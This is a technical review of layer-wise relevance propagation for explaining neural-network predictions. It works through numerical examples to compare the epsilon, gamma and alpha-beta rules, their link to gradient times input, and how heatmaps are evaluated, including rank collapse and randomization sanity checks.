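# Parameter Sensitivity and Rule Mixing in Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

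## Attribution heatmaps, gradient times input and relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network by dividing it among the input features, which may be pixels, words or variables in a table. For example, LRP takes the score that an image classifier gives to the class "rooster" and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it. These shares form an attribution heatmap, in which red usually marks the features that push the output up and blue those that push it down. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers, and researchers later extended it to networks that process text.

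LRP is a family of calculations. For every layer, the user picks a propagation rule, the formula that divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons below it. Several of the common rules also have a parameter that the user must set. A setting is one complete choice of rules and parameter values. Different settings can produce visibly different heatmaps for the same network and photograph.

### The question a heatmap answers

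Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish what makes an image a car from what would make it more or less of a car. An attribution heatmap should show what makes it a car, but the gradient of the output measures how the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel, so it shows only what would make the image more or less of one.

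*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a linear model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first would have supplied 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second 10,000, which reverses the ranking. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives exactly these amounts. For a neural network with output f and inputs x_i, this method is called gradient times input, and it gives feature i the score x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

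The output being explained is normally the logit, the raw class score before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) recommends the logit because a probability cannot exceed one. When several redundant features all support a confident prediction, they share that small total, so each looks unimportant.

Whichever method produces it, a heatmap is limited by having only one number per feature. In the function f(x, y) = x · y, for example, the two inputs matter only jointly, so any division of the credit between them is a convention. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for the methods they compared, including LRP. They required the scores of any group of features to add up to the change in output caused by removing that group. None of the methods can meet this requirement for groups of every size unless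 the model behaves linearly.

### LRP-0 and its equivalence to gradient times input

Most of the networks in this literature use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Let a_j be the activation of neuron j and w_jk the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer. Neuron j contributes z_jk = a_j w_jk to neuron k. Neuron k adds the contributions it receives and a constant, the bias b_k, to get z_k = Σ_j z_jk + b_k, and its activation is a_k = max(0, z_k).

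Relevance, written R, is the quantity that LRP passes backwards. At the output neuron it equals the output itself. The parameter-free rule, LRP-0, then divides the relevance of each neuron in proportion to the contributions it received:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / z_k) R_k

The sum runs over the neurons k that j feeds, and inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on. Suppose an output neuron has a bias of 1 and two inputs. The first input has activation 2 and weight 3, so it contributes 6, and the second has activation 1 and weight −2, so it contributes −2. The output, and so the relevance to be distributed, is 5. LRP-0 gives the first input 6/5 of this relevance, which is 6, and the second −2/5, which is −2. Gradient times input gives the same values, 2 · 3 = 6 and 1 · (−2) = −2.

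The agreement holds at any depth, though this was not obvious at first. In May 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLUs. A month earlier, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) had distinguished LRP from backpropagation on the ground that LRP does not use gradients, which is correct as a description of the procedure.

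The proof takes a few lines. Write the relevance of every neuron as its activation times some factor, R_k = a_k c_k. At the output the factor is 1. For an active neuron z_k equals a_k, so the denominator of LRP-0 cancels against the activation:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / a_k) · a_k c_k = a_j · Σ_k w_jk c_k, with k running over the active neurons

The factor of neuron j is therefore c_j = Σ_k w_jk c_k. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the output with respect to a_j by the same recursion, since a ReLU has slope 1 when active and 0 otherwise. At the input layer, the factor is ∂f/∂x_i, so the relevance is x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. The argument also holds for max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several activations, because relevance propagation passes all the relevance, and backpropagation all the gradient, to the neuron with the largest activation.

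Ancona and colleagues generalized the result to other activation functions. For a function φ, LRP-0 equals the input times a modified gradient that uses the ratio φ(z)/z in place of the slope φ′(z). The ratio and the slope are equal for ReLUs. The sigmoid and softplus functions are not zero at z = 0, so their ratio grows without limit as z approaches zero. In experiments with these functions, the scores were concentrated on a few features and made no sense.

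Biases complicate the bookkeeping. LRP aims at conservation, the property that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so that the heatmap adds up to the output. In the example above the two inputs together hold 4, while the output is 5. The missing unit belongs to the bias, which sits in the denominator and so takes a share, but which has no pixel to display it on. For a whole ReLU network the accounts read

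f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂b_k

where the second sum covers every bias in the network. Without biases it vanishes and the heatmap adds up exactly, as Montavon and colleagues note. With them, the "leak" can run in either direction. Change the bias in the example from 1 to −3 and the output falls to 1, yet the inputs still hold 6 and −2, four times the output between them.

Leaving the bias out of the denominator would give the inputs in the first example relevances of 7.5 and −2.5. These add up to 5, so relevance is conserved, but they no longer equal gradient times input. Two programs described as LRP-0 can differ only in whether the denominator includes the bias.

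The later rules are designed to break the equality by altering the ratio z_jk / z_k. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, the gamma rule enlarges positive weights, and the alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately. When epsilon is small, the difference is slight. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) omits the epsilon rule from its results because its scores were identical to those of LRP-0.

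One weakness of gradient times input remains after all three changes. A neuron that is switched off has zero activation, so it receives no relevance, even though its being off may carry information. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contain two patterns together. Gradient times input missed one of the patterns. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both by comparing each activation with its value on a reference input.

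### Shattered gradients

If LRP-0 is gradient times input, it inherits the gradient's flaws, including its erratic behaviour in deep networks. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) examined randomly initialized ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, with almost no relation between its values at neighbouring inputs.

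The explanation is based on counting paths. For a typical pair of inputs, half of the neurons in a layer are active for each input, but only a quarter are active for both. Each layer therefore halves the correlation between the two gradients, leaving 1/2^L after L layers, or about one in a thousand after ten. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. When these networks use batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

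These theorems concern fully connected networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, but it does not seem to disappear. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a trained image classifier with 16 weight layers. The score for "barbell" changed smoothly from frame to frame, while its gradient changed erratically. This is only one example, but it shows that two frames that look alike and get similar scores can receive quite different heatmaps.

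This noise is the main reason LRP has parameters, though not the original one. The constant in the epsilon rule first served to keep the denominator away from zero. In a ReLU network, a small denominator affects only arithmetic precision, because it cancels, as the derivation above shows. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a more useful effect, which is that epsilon absorbs relevance where the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradict each other. They recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image classifier, and rules that favour positive contributions for the convolutional layers below.

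It is debatable whether the fine-grained variation in gradients should be called "noise". *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) traces it to the network's architecture, particularly the sharp bends that ReLUs put into the network's function. On that view, a ragged heatmap may accurately reflect the function. A parameter that smooths the heatmap makes it easier to read, but this does not show that the smoothed version describes the model.

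### How researchers judge a heatmap

People prefer explanations that match their own expectations, even when the network works differently, so looking at heatmaps cannot show which one describes the network accurately. Researchers therefore score heatmaps with several measures, not all of which assess the same property.

Pixel-flipping removes features from most to least relevant and records how fast the output falls. A steep fall suggests that the heatmap highlights features the model uses. Which method does best can depend on how many features are removed. When Ancona and colleagues ran such a test on a handwritten zero, one method did better for roughly the first 20 pixels and another did better after that.

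Localization is the share of positive relevance that lies inside the object's bounding box or mask. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also divide this share by the fraction of the image that the box covers, so a heatmap with equal relevance everywhere scores 1. LRP-0 scored 2.13 with the 13-layer CaffeNet on Pascal VOC photographs, but only 1.35 with the 21-layer VGG-16 on ImageNet (their layer counts include more than the weight layers). They attribute the drop to shattered gradients in the deeper network. The images also differed, so the drop alone is weak evidence for this explanation, but the ranking of the rules changed too. LRP-0 scored higher than a uniform alpha-beta rule with CaffeNet and lower with VGG-16. The measure assumes that the model relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings, and found that covering the object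 lowered the class score more.

Sparseness measures how far the relevance concentrates on a few features. A sparse heatmap is easy to read, and it can still be wrong.

Robustness is the similarity between the heatmaps of an input and a slightly altered copy. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) measures it as the correlation between heatmaps before and after adding a little random noise to the image. In a network trained to have stable explanations, the correlation was 0.76 for gradient times input and 0.98 for LRP. LRP was also clearly more stable in the ordinary ReLU network. In that network, LRP-0 would have scored the same as gradient times input, so LRP's advantage there must come from the choice of rule.

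The random-logit test compares the heatmap for one output of a model with the heatmap for another, randomly chosen output. If the two are nearly the same, they have low target sensitivity, meaning they mark what is conspicuous in the image and contain little information about the class. Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed heatmaps for a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. When they applied either LRP-0 or an alpha-beta rule to all layers of VGG-16, the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" highlighted largely the same areas.

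A setting can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and none of them provides a correct heatmap to compare against. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that a heatmap is meaningful only together with them. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two settings of LRP can disagree in the same way, even though the method is the same.

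The central question is therefore how much of a heatmap comes from the model and how much from the LRP setting. When the model, input and target output are the same, any difference between two LRP heatmaps comes from the setting. If both the model and the setting differ, we cannot tell from the heatmaps alone how much each contributes to the difference.

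## What epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta do at one neuron

A propagation rule works on one neuron at a time, so a single neuron can show what the rule's parameter does. Suppose a ReLU neuron without bias receives contributions of +4, +1 and −3 from three inputs, so its activation is 2, and its relevance is also 2. LRP-0 assigns the inputs scores of 4, 1 and −3. These correctly sum to 2, but their absolute values sum to 8, four times the neuron's relevance, because the positive and negative contributions largely cancel. At this neuron, the epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules all reduce the sum of absolute values, each in a different way.

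### The epsilon rule

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed the epsilon rule as a repair to LRP-0. For a given amount of relevance, LRP-0 scores grow without limit as the sum of the contributions approaches zero, so the rule moves that sum away from zero by a constant ε ≥ 0:

R_j = Σ_k z_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

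Here sign(z_k) is 1 if z_k is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. With ε = 0.5, the denominator of the example neuron rises from 2 to 2.5, so each input receives 80% of its LRP-0 relevance. The new values are 3.2, 0.8 and −2.4, which add up to 1.6. Epsilon absorbs the remaining 0.4.

How much relevance epsilon absorbs depends on how strongly the inputs drive the neuron. An active neuron without bias passes on the fraction z_k / (z_k + ε) of its relevance, where z_k is the sum of its input contributions. With ε = 0.5, that is 95% for a neuron with z_k = 10 and 17% for one with z_k = 0.1. If epsilon is much larger than every z_k in a layer, the fraction is roughly z_k / ε, which is proportional to z_k. A large epsilon thus lets only strongly driven neurons pass on much relevance, and as epsilon goes to infinity, it absorbs all of it.

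Epsilon leaves the proportions of relevance among one neuron's inputs unchanged. It changes the heatmap because an input usually feeds many neurons, and epsilon changes the relative amounts of relevance the input receives from them. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 in the fully connected layers of a classifier for tissue images. Whether 1 is large depends on the typical size of z_k in those layers, which varies between networks.

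Some papers, including *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025), leave out the sign term. This makes no difference for an active ReLU neuron, where z_k is positive. But for an output neuron with a score of −0.5, adding ε = 0.5 makes the denominator zero.

Bach and colleagues did not use epsilon in their own experiments on handwritten digits. They noted that it makes relevance leak from layer to layer, particularly when the heatmap explains the score of a digit other than the one in the image.

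### The alpha-beta rule

The same 2015 paper contains a second repair that is meant to avoid this leak. The alpha-beta rule separates the contributions by sign and divides each group by its own total, so the small difference between two large numbers never appears in a denominator. Write z_jk⁺ for a contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z_jk⁻ for a contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Then

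R_j = Σ_k (α · z_jk⁺ / Σ_i z_ik⁺ − β · z_jk⁻ / Σ_i z_ik⁻) · R_k, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

Montavon and colleagues, in their 2017 tutorial, interpret the two terms as separate flows. The inputs that excited the neuron share an amount α R_k, and the inputs that inhibited it share a "counter-relevance" of −β R_k. With α = 1 and β = 0, the example neuron's inputs receive 1.6, 0.4 and 0. This positive-only setting is also called the z⁺-rule or excitation backprop. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs receive 3.2, 0.8 and −2.

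The sign convention for β differs between papers. Bach and colleagues add the two terms and require α + β = 1, so what this text calls α = 2, β = 1 is α = 2, β = −1 in their notation. Their version also allows α = β = 1/2, which they use to illustrate conservation. At the example neuron, that setting would give scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 1, so the input with the negative contribution would receive the largest positive score. The condition β ≥ 0 in this text's notation excludes such settings.

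A less obvious drawback of the rule is that the amount of negative relevance does not depend on the amount of inhibition. If the third input contributes −0.01 instead of −3, activation and relevance are both 4.99. LRP-0 gives this input −0.01. With α = 2 and β = 1 it receives −4.99, about 500 times as much, because it is the only inhibiting input and so receives all the negative relevance. If there is no inhibiting input, the second term becomes zero divided by zero. A program that sets this term to zero assigns 2 R_k to the positive inputs, so the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received. For β > 0, the rule therefore conserves relevance only at neurons with contributions of both signs.

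### The gamma rule

The gamma rule came four years later, from Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). It enlarges the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ and then divides relevance in the same way as LRP-0:

R_j = Σ_k a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) · R_k

where w_jk⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The purpose, as Nyiri and Gibaru describe it, is to favour positive over negative evidence and so obtain smoother, less noisy explanations in the layers close to the input. With γ = 0.25 the contributions of the example neuron become 5, 1.25 and −3, which add up to 3.25. Dividing the relevance of 2 in these proportions gives about 3.08, 0.77 and −1.85.

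Setting γ = 0 gives LRP-0. As γ grows, the positive contributions increase and the negative one matters less by comparison. The third input receives −0.86 at γ = 1 and −0.12 at γ = 10. In the limit it receives nothing, and the rule becomes the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, as Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. This equivalence holds when the activations are non-negative, since only then does a positive weight always mean a positive contribution.

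### The settings side by side

| Rule | Input with +4 | Input with +1 | Input with −3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 3.08 | 0.77 | −1.85 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 | 2 |

The first input gets four times as much relevance as the second in every row, because none of the rules changes the proportions among inputs of the same sign at a single neuron. Epsilon scales all three scores by the same factor and lowers the total. Gamma, alpha and beta leave the total at 2 but change the balance between positive and negative relevance. No score changes sign, but with β = 0 the third input's score drops to zero, so an input that worked against the neuron looks the same as an inactive one.

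The balance between positive and negative relevance depends on the cancellation ratio c, the size of the negative contributions divided by that of the positive ones. In the example c = 3/5 = 0.6. For an active neuron without bias, c is always below 1, and the rules that conserve relevance give the following amounts, as multiples of the neuron's relevance:

| Rule | Positive relevance | Negative relevance (size) |
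|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 / (1 − c) | c / (1 − c) |
| Gamma | (1 + γ) / (1 + γ − c) | c / (1 + γ − c) |
| Alpha-beta | α | β |

The gamma rule is therefore an alpha-beta rule whose alpha adjusts to each neuron, so it assigns little negative relevance where there is little inhibition. With fixed values of α = 2 and β = 1, the alpha-beta rule agrees with LRP-0 at c = 0.5. It assigns less negative relevance than LRP-0 above that point and more below it, so at neurons with little cancellation it increases the negative relevance it was meant to limit.

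### When the contributions nearly cancel

If the third contribution changes from −3 to −4.9, the sum falls to 0.1 and c rises to 0.98. If the neuron still had a relevance of 2, LRP-0 would give its inputs 80, 20 and −98. Bach and colleagues worried about this explosion, but in a ReLU network relevance normally shrinks with the activation, as shown by the proof that LRP-0 equals gradient times input. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 would more typically have a relevance of about 0.1, and LRP-0 would then give 4, 1 and −4.9.

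These scores are finite, but their combined size is 9.9, which is 99 times the relevance of the barely active neuron they come from. The combined size is 1.65 with ε = 0.5, 0.83 with γ = 0.25, 0.3 with α = 2 and β = 1, and 0.1 with α = 1 and β = 0. Unlike LRP-0, the gamma rule keeps the combined size below (2 + γ)/γ times the neuron's relevance, or 9 times for γ = 0.25, however close c comes to 1.

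A small network from the 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues shows how this affects a heatmap. It computes the larger of two non-negative inputs as half the sum of the activations of three hidden ReLU neurons, which respond to x_1 − x_2, x_2 − x_1 and x_1 + x_2. For inputs of 2 and 1.9, the output is 2. The x_1 − x_2 neuron has an activation of only 0.1 and a relevance of 0.05, but LRP-0 sends 1 from it to the first input and −0.95 to the second. The sum neuron has a relevance of 1.95 and sends them 1 and 0.95, so their total scores are 2 and 0. If the inputs change slightly, to 1.9 and 2, the output is still 2 but the scores reverse to 0 and 2.

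With α = 1 and β = 0, the two inputs in the same network receive relevances of 1.05 and 0.95, and after the swap 0.95 and 1.05, so the jump disappears. The smoother result may not be the better explanation, because lowering the second input from 1.9 to 0 would not change the output, yet the positive-only rule still assigns it almost half the relevance.

Relevance can explode when a program leaves the bias out of the denominator. A neuron with a bias of 2 and contributions that add up to 0.01 has an activation of 2.01. If its relevance is also 2.01, dividing by 0.01 multiplies each contribution by 201. Nyiri and Gibaru define LRP-0 without the bias. They trained a network with three fully connected layers on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds, and it reached 91% validation accuracy. They found that the pixels LRP-0 ranked highest were not very relevant to the digit. They attribute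 this to small denominators, and the missing bias may be part of the reason.

### Negative sums and negative activations

The gamma rule as given above assumes that the neuron's input sum is positive and that no activation is negative. Hidden ReLU layers meet both conditions, apart from complications with the bias. But class scores can be negative, normalized pixels often are, and activation functions such as leaky ReLU can produce negative values.

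An output neuron with contributions of +3, −4 and −1 has a score and relevance of −2. The negative contributions determined this outcome, but the gamma rule enlarges the positive one. With γ = 0.25, the sum moves from −2 to −1.25, which is closer to zero, so the inputs' relevance scores grow in magnitude to 6, −6.4 and −1.6. At γ = 2/3, the enlarged positive contribution offsets the negative ones, and the denominator is zero. At γ = 1, the sum is positive and the scores are −12, 8 and 2, all with the wrong sign.

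Negative activations cause problems for the gamma rule even if the sum of the contributions is positive. Suppose the contributions are again +4, +1 and −3, but the first comes from an activation of −2 and a weight of −2, and the third from an activation of −3 and a weight of 1. The gamma rule increases positive weights, so it enlarges the inhibiting contribution and leaves the largest supporting one unchanged. With γ = 0.25 the result is 5.33, 1.67 and −5, which is further from the positive-only result than LRP-0 was. With γ = 1 the denominator is again zero.

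The generalized gamma rule avoids both problems by looking at the sign of each contribution and comparing it with the sign of the sum. For a neuron without bias, the relevance that passes from neuron k to neuron j is

if z_k > 0: (z_jk + γ z_jk⁺) / Σ_i (z_ik + γ z_ik⁺) · R_k

if z_k < 0: (z_jk + γ z_jk⁻) / Σ_i (z_ik + γ z_ik⁻) · R_k

The rule enlarges the contributions that have the same sign as the sum, so the denominator always moves away from zero as gamma grows. For γ = 0.25, the output neuron with a score of −2 now gives relevances of 1.85, −3.08 and −0.77, which are the values from the original example with the signs reversed. For non-negative activations and a positive sum, the generalized rule is identical to the plain one. Zennit, a Python library for LRP, implements the generalized form.

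The positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0) does not have this safeguard. At the output neuron with a score of −2, it assigns all −2 to the single input that raised the score. The generalized gamma rule with a very large gamma divides the −2 between the two inputs that lowered it. So for negative sums, the gamma rule no longer approaches the positive-only rule as gamma grows.

### What deep Taylor decomposition justifies

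Bach and colleagues chose their rules because they conserve relevance, at least approximately, but many other rules do too. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives a more principled argument for one of the settings. It applies a first-order Taylor expansion to each neuron separately. The expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the slope times the distance from that point. The reference is a root point, a set of input activations at which the neuron's relevance is zero, so all the relevance comes from the slope-times-distance terms.

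Assume that the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a positive constant. Start from the actual activations a_j and reduce them in some direction v until the neuron's input sum reaches zero. The function is linear along this path, so the expansion is exact, and the relevance that passes from k to j is

v_j w_jk / Σ_i v_i w_ik · R_k

The direction determines the rule. If all activations shrink together (v_j = a_j), the path leads to the origin. The three contributions of the example neuron then fall by 4, 1 and −3, which are the LRP-0 scores. If only the activations with positive weights shrink, the sum of the positive contributions has to fall from 5 to 3 to balance the −3. Each positive contribution falls by 40%, so the first two inputs score 1.6 and 0.4. The third contribution does not change, so its input scores 0. This is the positive-only rule, with α = 1 and β = 0.

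Both paths stay within the values that a ReLU can produce, so the expansion alone gives no reason to prefer one. Montavon and colleagues add the requirements that the heatmap must add up to the output and must contain no negative scores. The positive-only rule meets both. They note that the second requirement amounts to assuming that the model detected no contradictory evidence in the image, so someone who wants to see such evidence has no reason to accept it. The two requirements are also quite weak. A heatmap that spreads the output evenly over all pixels would satisfy them, as would one that assigns it all to the first pixel.

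The derivation needs two more conditions that trained networks meet only in part. First, biases must be zero or negative, because a neuron with a positive bias can be active even when all its inputs are zero, and the path may then never reach a root. In their experiments with ImageNet classifiers, Montavon and colleagues treated positive biases as additional neurons that receive a share of the relevance. Second, the "constant" must actually be constant, although it depends on the same activations as the neuron. The 2017 tutorial argues that this dependence is indirect and diluted by sums over many neurons, which makes the approximation plausible but not proven. Layers whose inputs can be negative, such as the pixel layer, have different permitted values, so the same method leads to other rules.

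The direction v_j = (1 + γ) a_j for positive weights and v_j = a_j for the others reproduces the gamma rule. Every gamma has its own path and root, so the expansion gives no reason to prefer 0.25 over 10, and any finite value leaves some negative scores. The epsilon rule corresponds to stopping before the root. With ε = 0.5, the reference point lies at 20% of the original activations, where the example neuron still has an output of 0.4, the amount that epsilon absorbs.

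The case for α = 2 and β = 1 is even weaker, because these values match an expansion at a permitted root only if c is at least 0.5. With less cancellation, the root would require negative activations, which a ReLU cannot produce. At the neuron with the contribution of −0.01, for example, no permitted root would explain a score of −4.99.

Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that users typically chose epsilon and alpha for the quality of the resulting heatmaps. In their own comparison, the deep Taylor rules produced similar heatmaps across networks and datasets, whereas the best LRP parameters varied. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for CaffeNet, but it often made the heatmaps too sparse for the deeper GoogleNet and produced much negative relevance on handwritten digits. The LRP heatmaps were sharper and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, but the deep Taylor argument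 does not explain these advantages.

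## How the effect of a parameter grows with depth

For a given image, a propagation rule assigns fixed shares of each neuron's relevance to the neurons below, so LRP multiplies the relevance by a matrix at each layer. The entry in row j and column k is the share of neuron k's relevance that goes to neuron j. For the neuron with contributions of +4, +1 and −3, the LRP-0 column is 2, 0.5 and −1.5. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives one matrix for the whole network, with a row for each pixel and a column for each class. Each column is the heatmap for one class, divided by the class score. A parameter affects every matrix in this product, so changing it slightly can have a large effect in a deep network.

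*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) points out that every column adds up to one under the gamma rule but not under the epsilon rule. The losses to epsilon therefore compound with each layer. If every neuron passes on 80% of its relevance, as the example neuron does with ε = 0.5, 33% remains after five layers and 11% after ten.

### How large the scores can become

Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, use the matrix product to limit how large the scores in a heatmap can become. They add up the absolute values of all scores, so that positive and negative relevance cannot hide each other. At a single neuron with cancellation ratio c, the gamma rule multiplies this sum by

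(1 + γ + c) / (1 + γ − c) = 1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

A layer has many neurons, so let c now be the largest cancellation ratio among its active neurons. No neuron can then enlarge its relevance by more than this factor. Where a lower neuron receives relevance from several neurons above, positive and negative amounts may cancel, which only makes the sum of absolute values smaller. The factor is therefore an upper bound for the whole layer. The next layer starts from the enlarged sum, so the bounds multiply:

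Σ_i |R_i| ≤ |f(x)| · Π_l (1 + 2c_l / (1 − c_l + γ))

where the product runs over the layers l. The derivation assumes ReLU neurons and leaves out biases.

The table below applies this bound to networks in which c = 0.6 in every layer. For α = 2 and β = 1, the factor is at most α + β = 3 for any c. The formula for the gamma rule comes from Maess and colleagues, but the numbers are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

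| Setting | One layer | Five layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (γ = 0) | 4 | 1,024 | about 1,050,000 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.85 | 187 | about 34,900 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.86 | 22 | 488 |
| Gamma in the limit, or α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | 243 | about 59,000 |

Raising gamma from 0 to 0.25 lowers the bound by a factor of 1.4 in one layer, 5.5 in five and 30 in ten.

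Actual heatmaps can stay far below these bounds. In the small network that computes the larger of 2 and 1.9, the neuron for x_1 − x_2 has c = 0.95, so the LRP-0 bound for its layer is 39. The actual sum of absolute values is 2 both before and after the layer, because this neuron has little relevance and most of what it passes on cancels with relevance from another neuron. The bound is reached only if every neuron with nonzero relevance has the largest c and no such cancellation occurs.

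On the other hand, c = 0.6 is probably too low for the largest ratio in a wide layer, where some neuron is usually barely active. A small gamma mainly affects such neurons, whose contributions nearly cancel, because the gamma rule, unlike LRP-0, limits the factor however close c comes to 1. With γ = 0.04, the factor falls only from 4 to 3.7 for a neuron with c = 0.6, but from 199 to 41 for one with c = 0.99.

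### Why positive-only heatmaps become alike

With α = 1 and β = 0, the sum of absolute relevance values cannot grow, but the heatmaps for different classes become more similar with every layer. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) attribute this growing similarity to the lack of negative entries in the matrices that propagate relevance between layers.

Suppose every layer of a network with two inputs and two outputs has the same matrix, with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). After one layer, the two outputs have clearly different heatmaps. After five, their heatmaps are (0.670, 0.330) and (0.660, 0.340). When the entries of each column are non-negative and add up to one, each new heatmap is a weighted average of the previous ones, so it lies between them. Here, every layer multiplies the difference between the heatmaps by 0.4. Negative entries remove this restriction,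 so the difference can grow. With columns (1.2, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), every layer multiplies it by 1.1.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to have a limit, and excludes limits with a zero column or two orthogonal columns. Once the product has rank one, the last layer, which separates the classes, can change only the scale or sign of the heatmap.

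The theorem does not establish how close a real network, with finitely many layers, comes to this limit. Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions. Convolutions converge more slowly because each neuron sees only part of the image, and convolutions with 1 × 1 kernels converge only within each image location. To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They tested VGG-16 and the residual network ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, as well as a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

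Every modified backpropagation method tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, in which positive and negative relevance influence each other. With α = 1 and β = 0, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The resulting VGG-16 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

The standard setting α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although its matrices contain negative entries. Negative entries are therefore necessary but not sufficient to avoid the collapse. With this setting, a matrix can collapse to rank one and still contain very large numbers. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker in VGG-16 but still considerable in ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues found that sufficiently large values of α and β prevent convergence but make the heatmaps noisy.

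Using LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers only partly helped. In VGG-16, the upper layers could then make whole regions of the heatmap stronger or weaker, but fine detail within a region hardly changed. In ResNet-50, the global convergence remained. That network has a single fully connected layer, and the averaging layer below it sends the same relevance vector to every location.

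### The dispute over randomization tests

Rank collapse suggests a simple check: damage the upper layers and see whether the heatmap changes. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had already proposed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Their test replaces learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively. They argue that the weights encode what a model has learned, so a heatmap must depend on them to be useful for debugging.

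Sixt and colleagues ran the cumulative version of the test on VGG-16, starting from the last layer, and compared heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. The methods that had converged in the cosine test kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that do not modify the gradient did react to randomization, which supports the other half of the pattern.

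Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that included several of the original developers of LRP, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The paper begins by comparing two kinds of test. In the first, they covered the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and recorded how fast the class score fell. Several LRP variants did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a reference image and the actual one. In the second, the randomization test, the ranking was reversed.

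They give two reasons for distrusting the randomization ranking. The first is that SSIM, the similarity measure, contains the covariance between two heatmaps, which is zero on average if one of them is random noise. Noise therefore gets close to the best possible score while containing no information about the model. This raises the score of gradient times input, because shattered gradients resemble noise.

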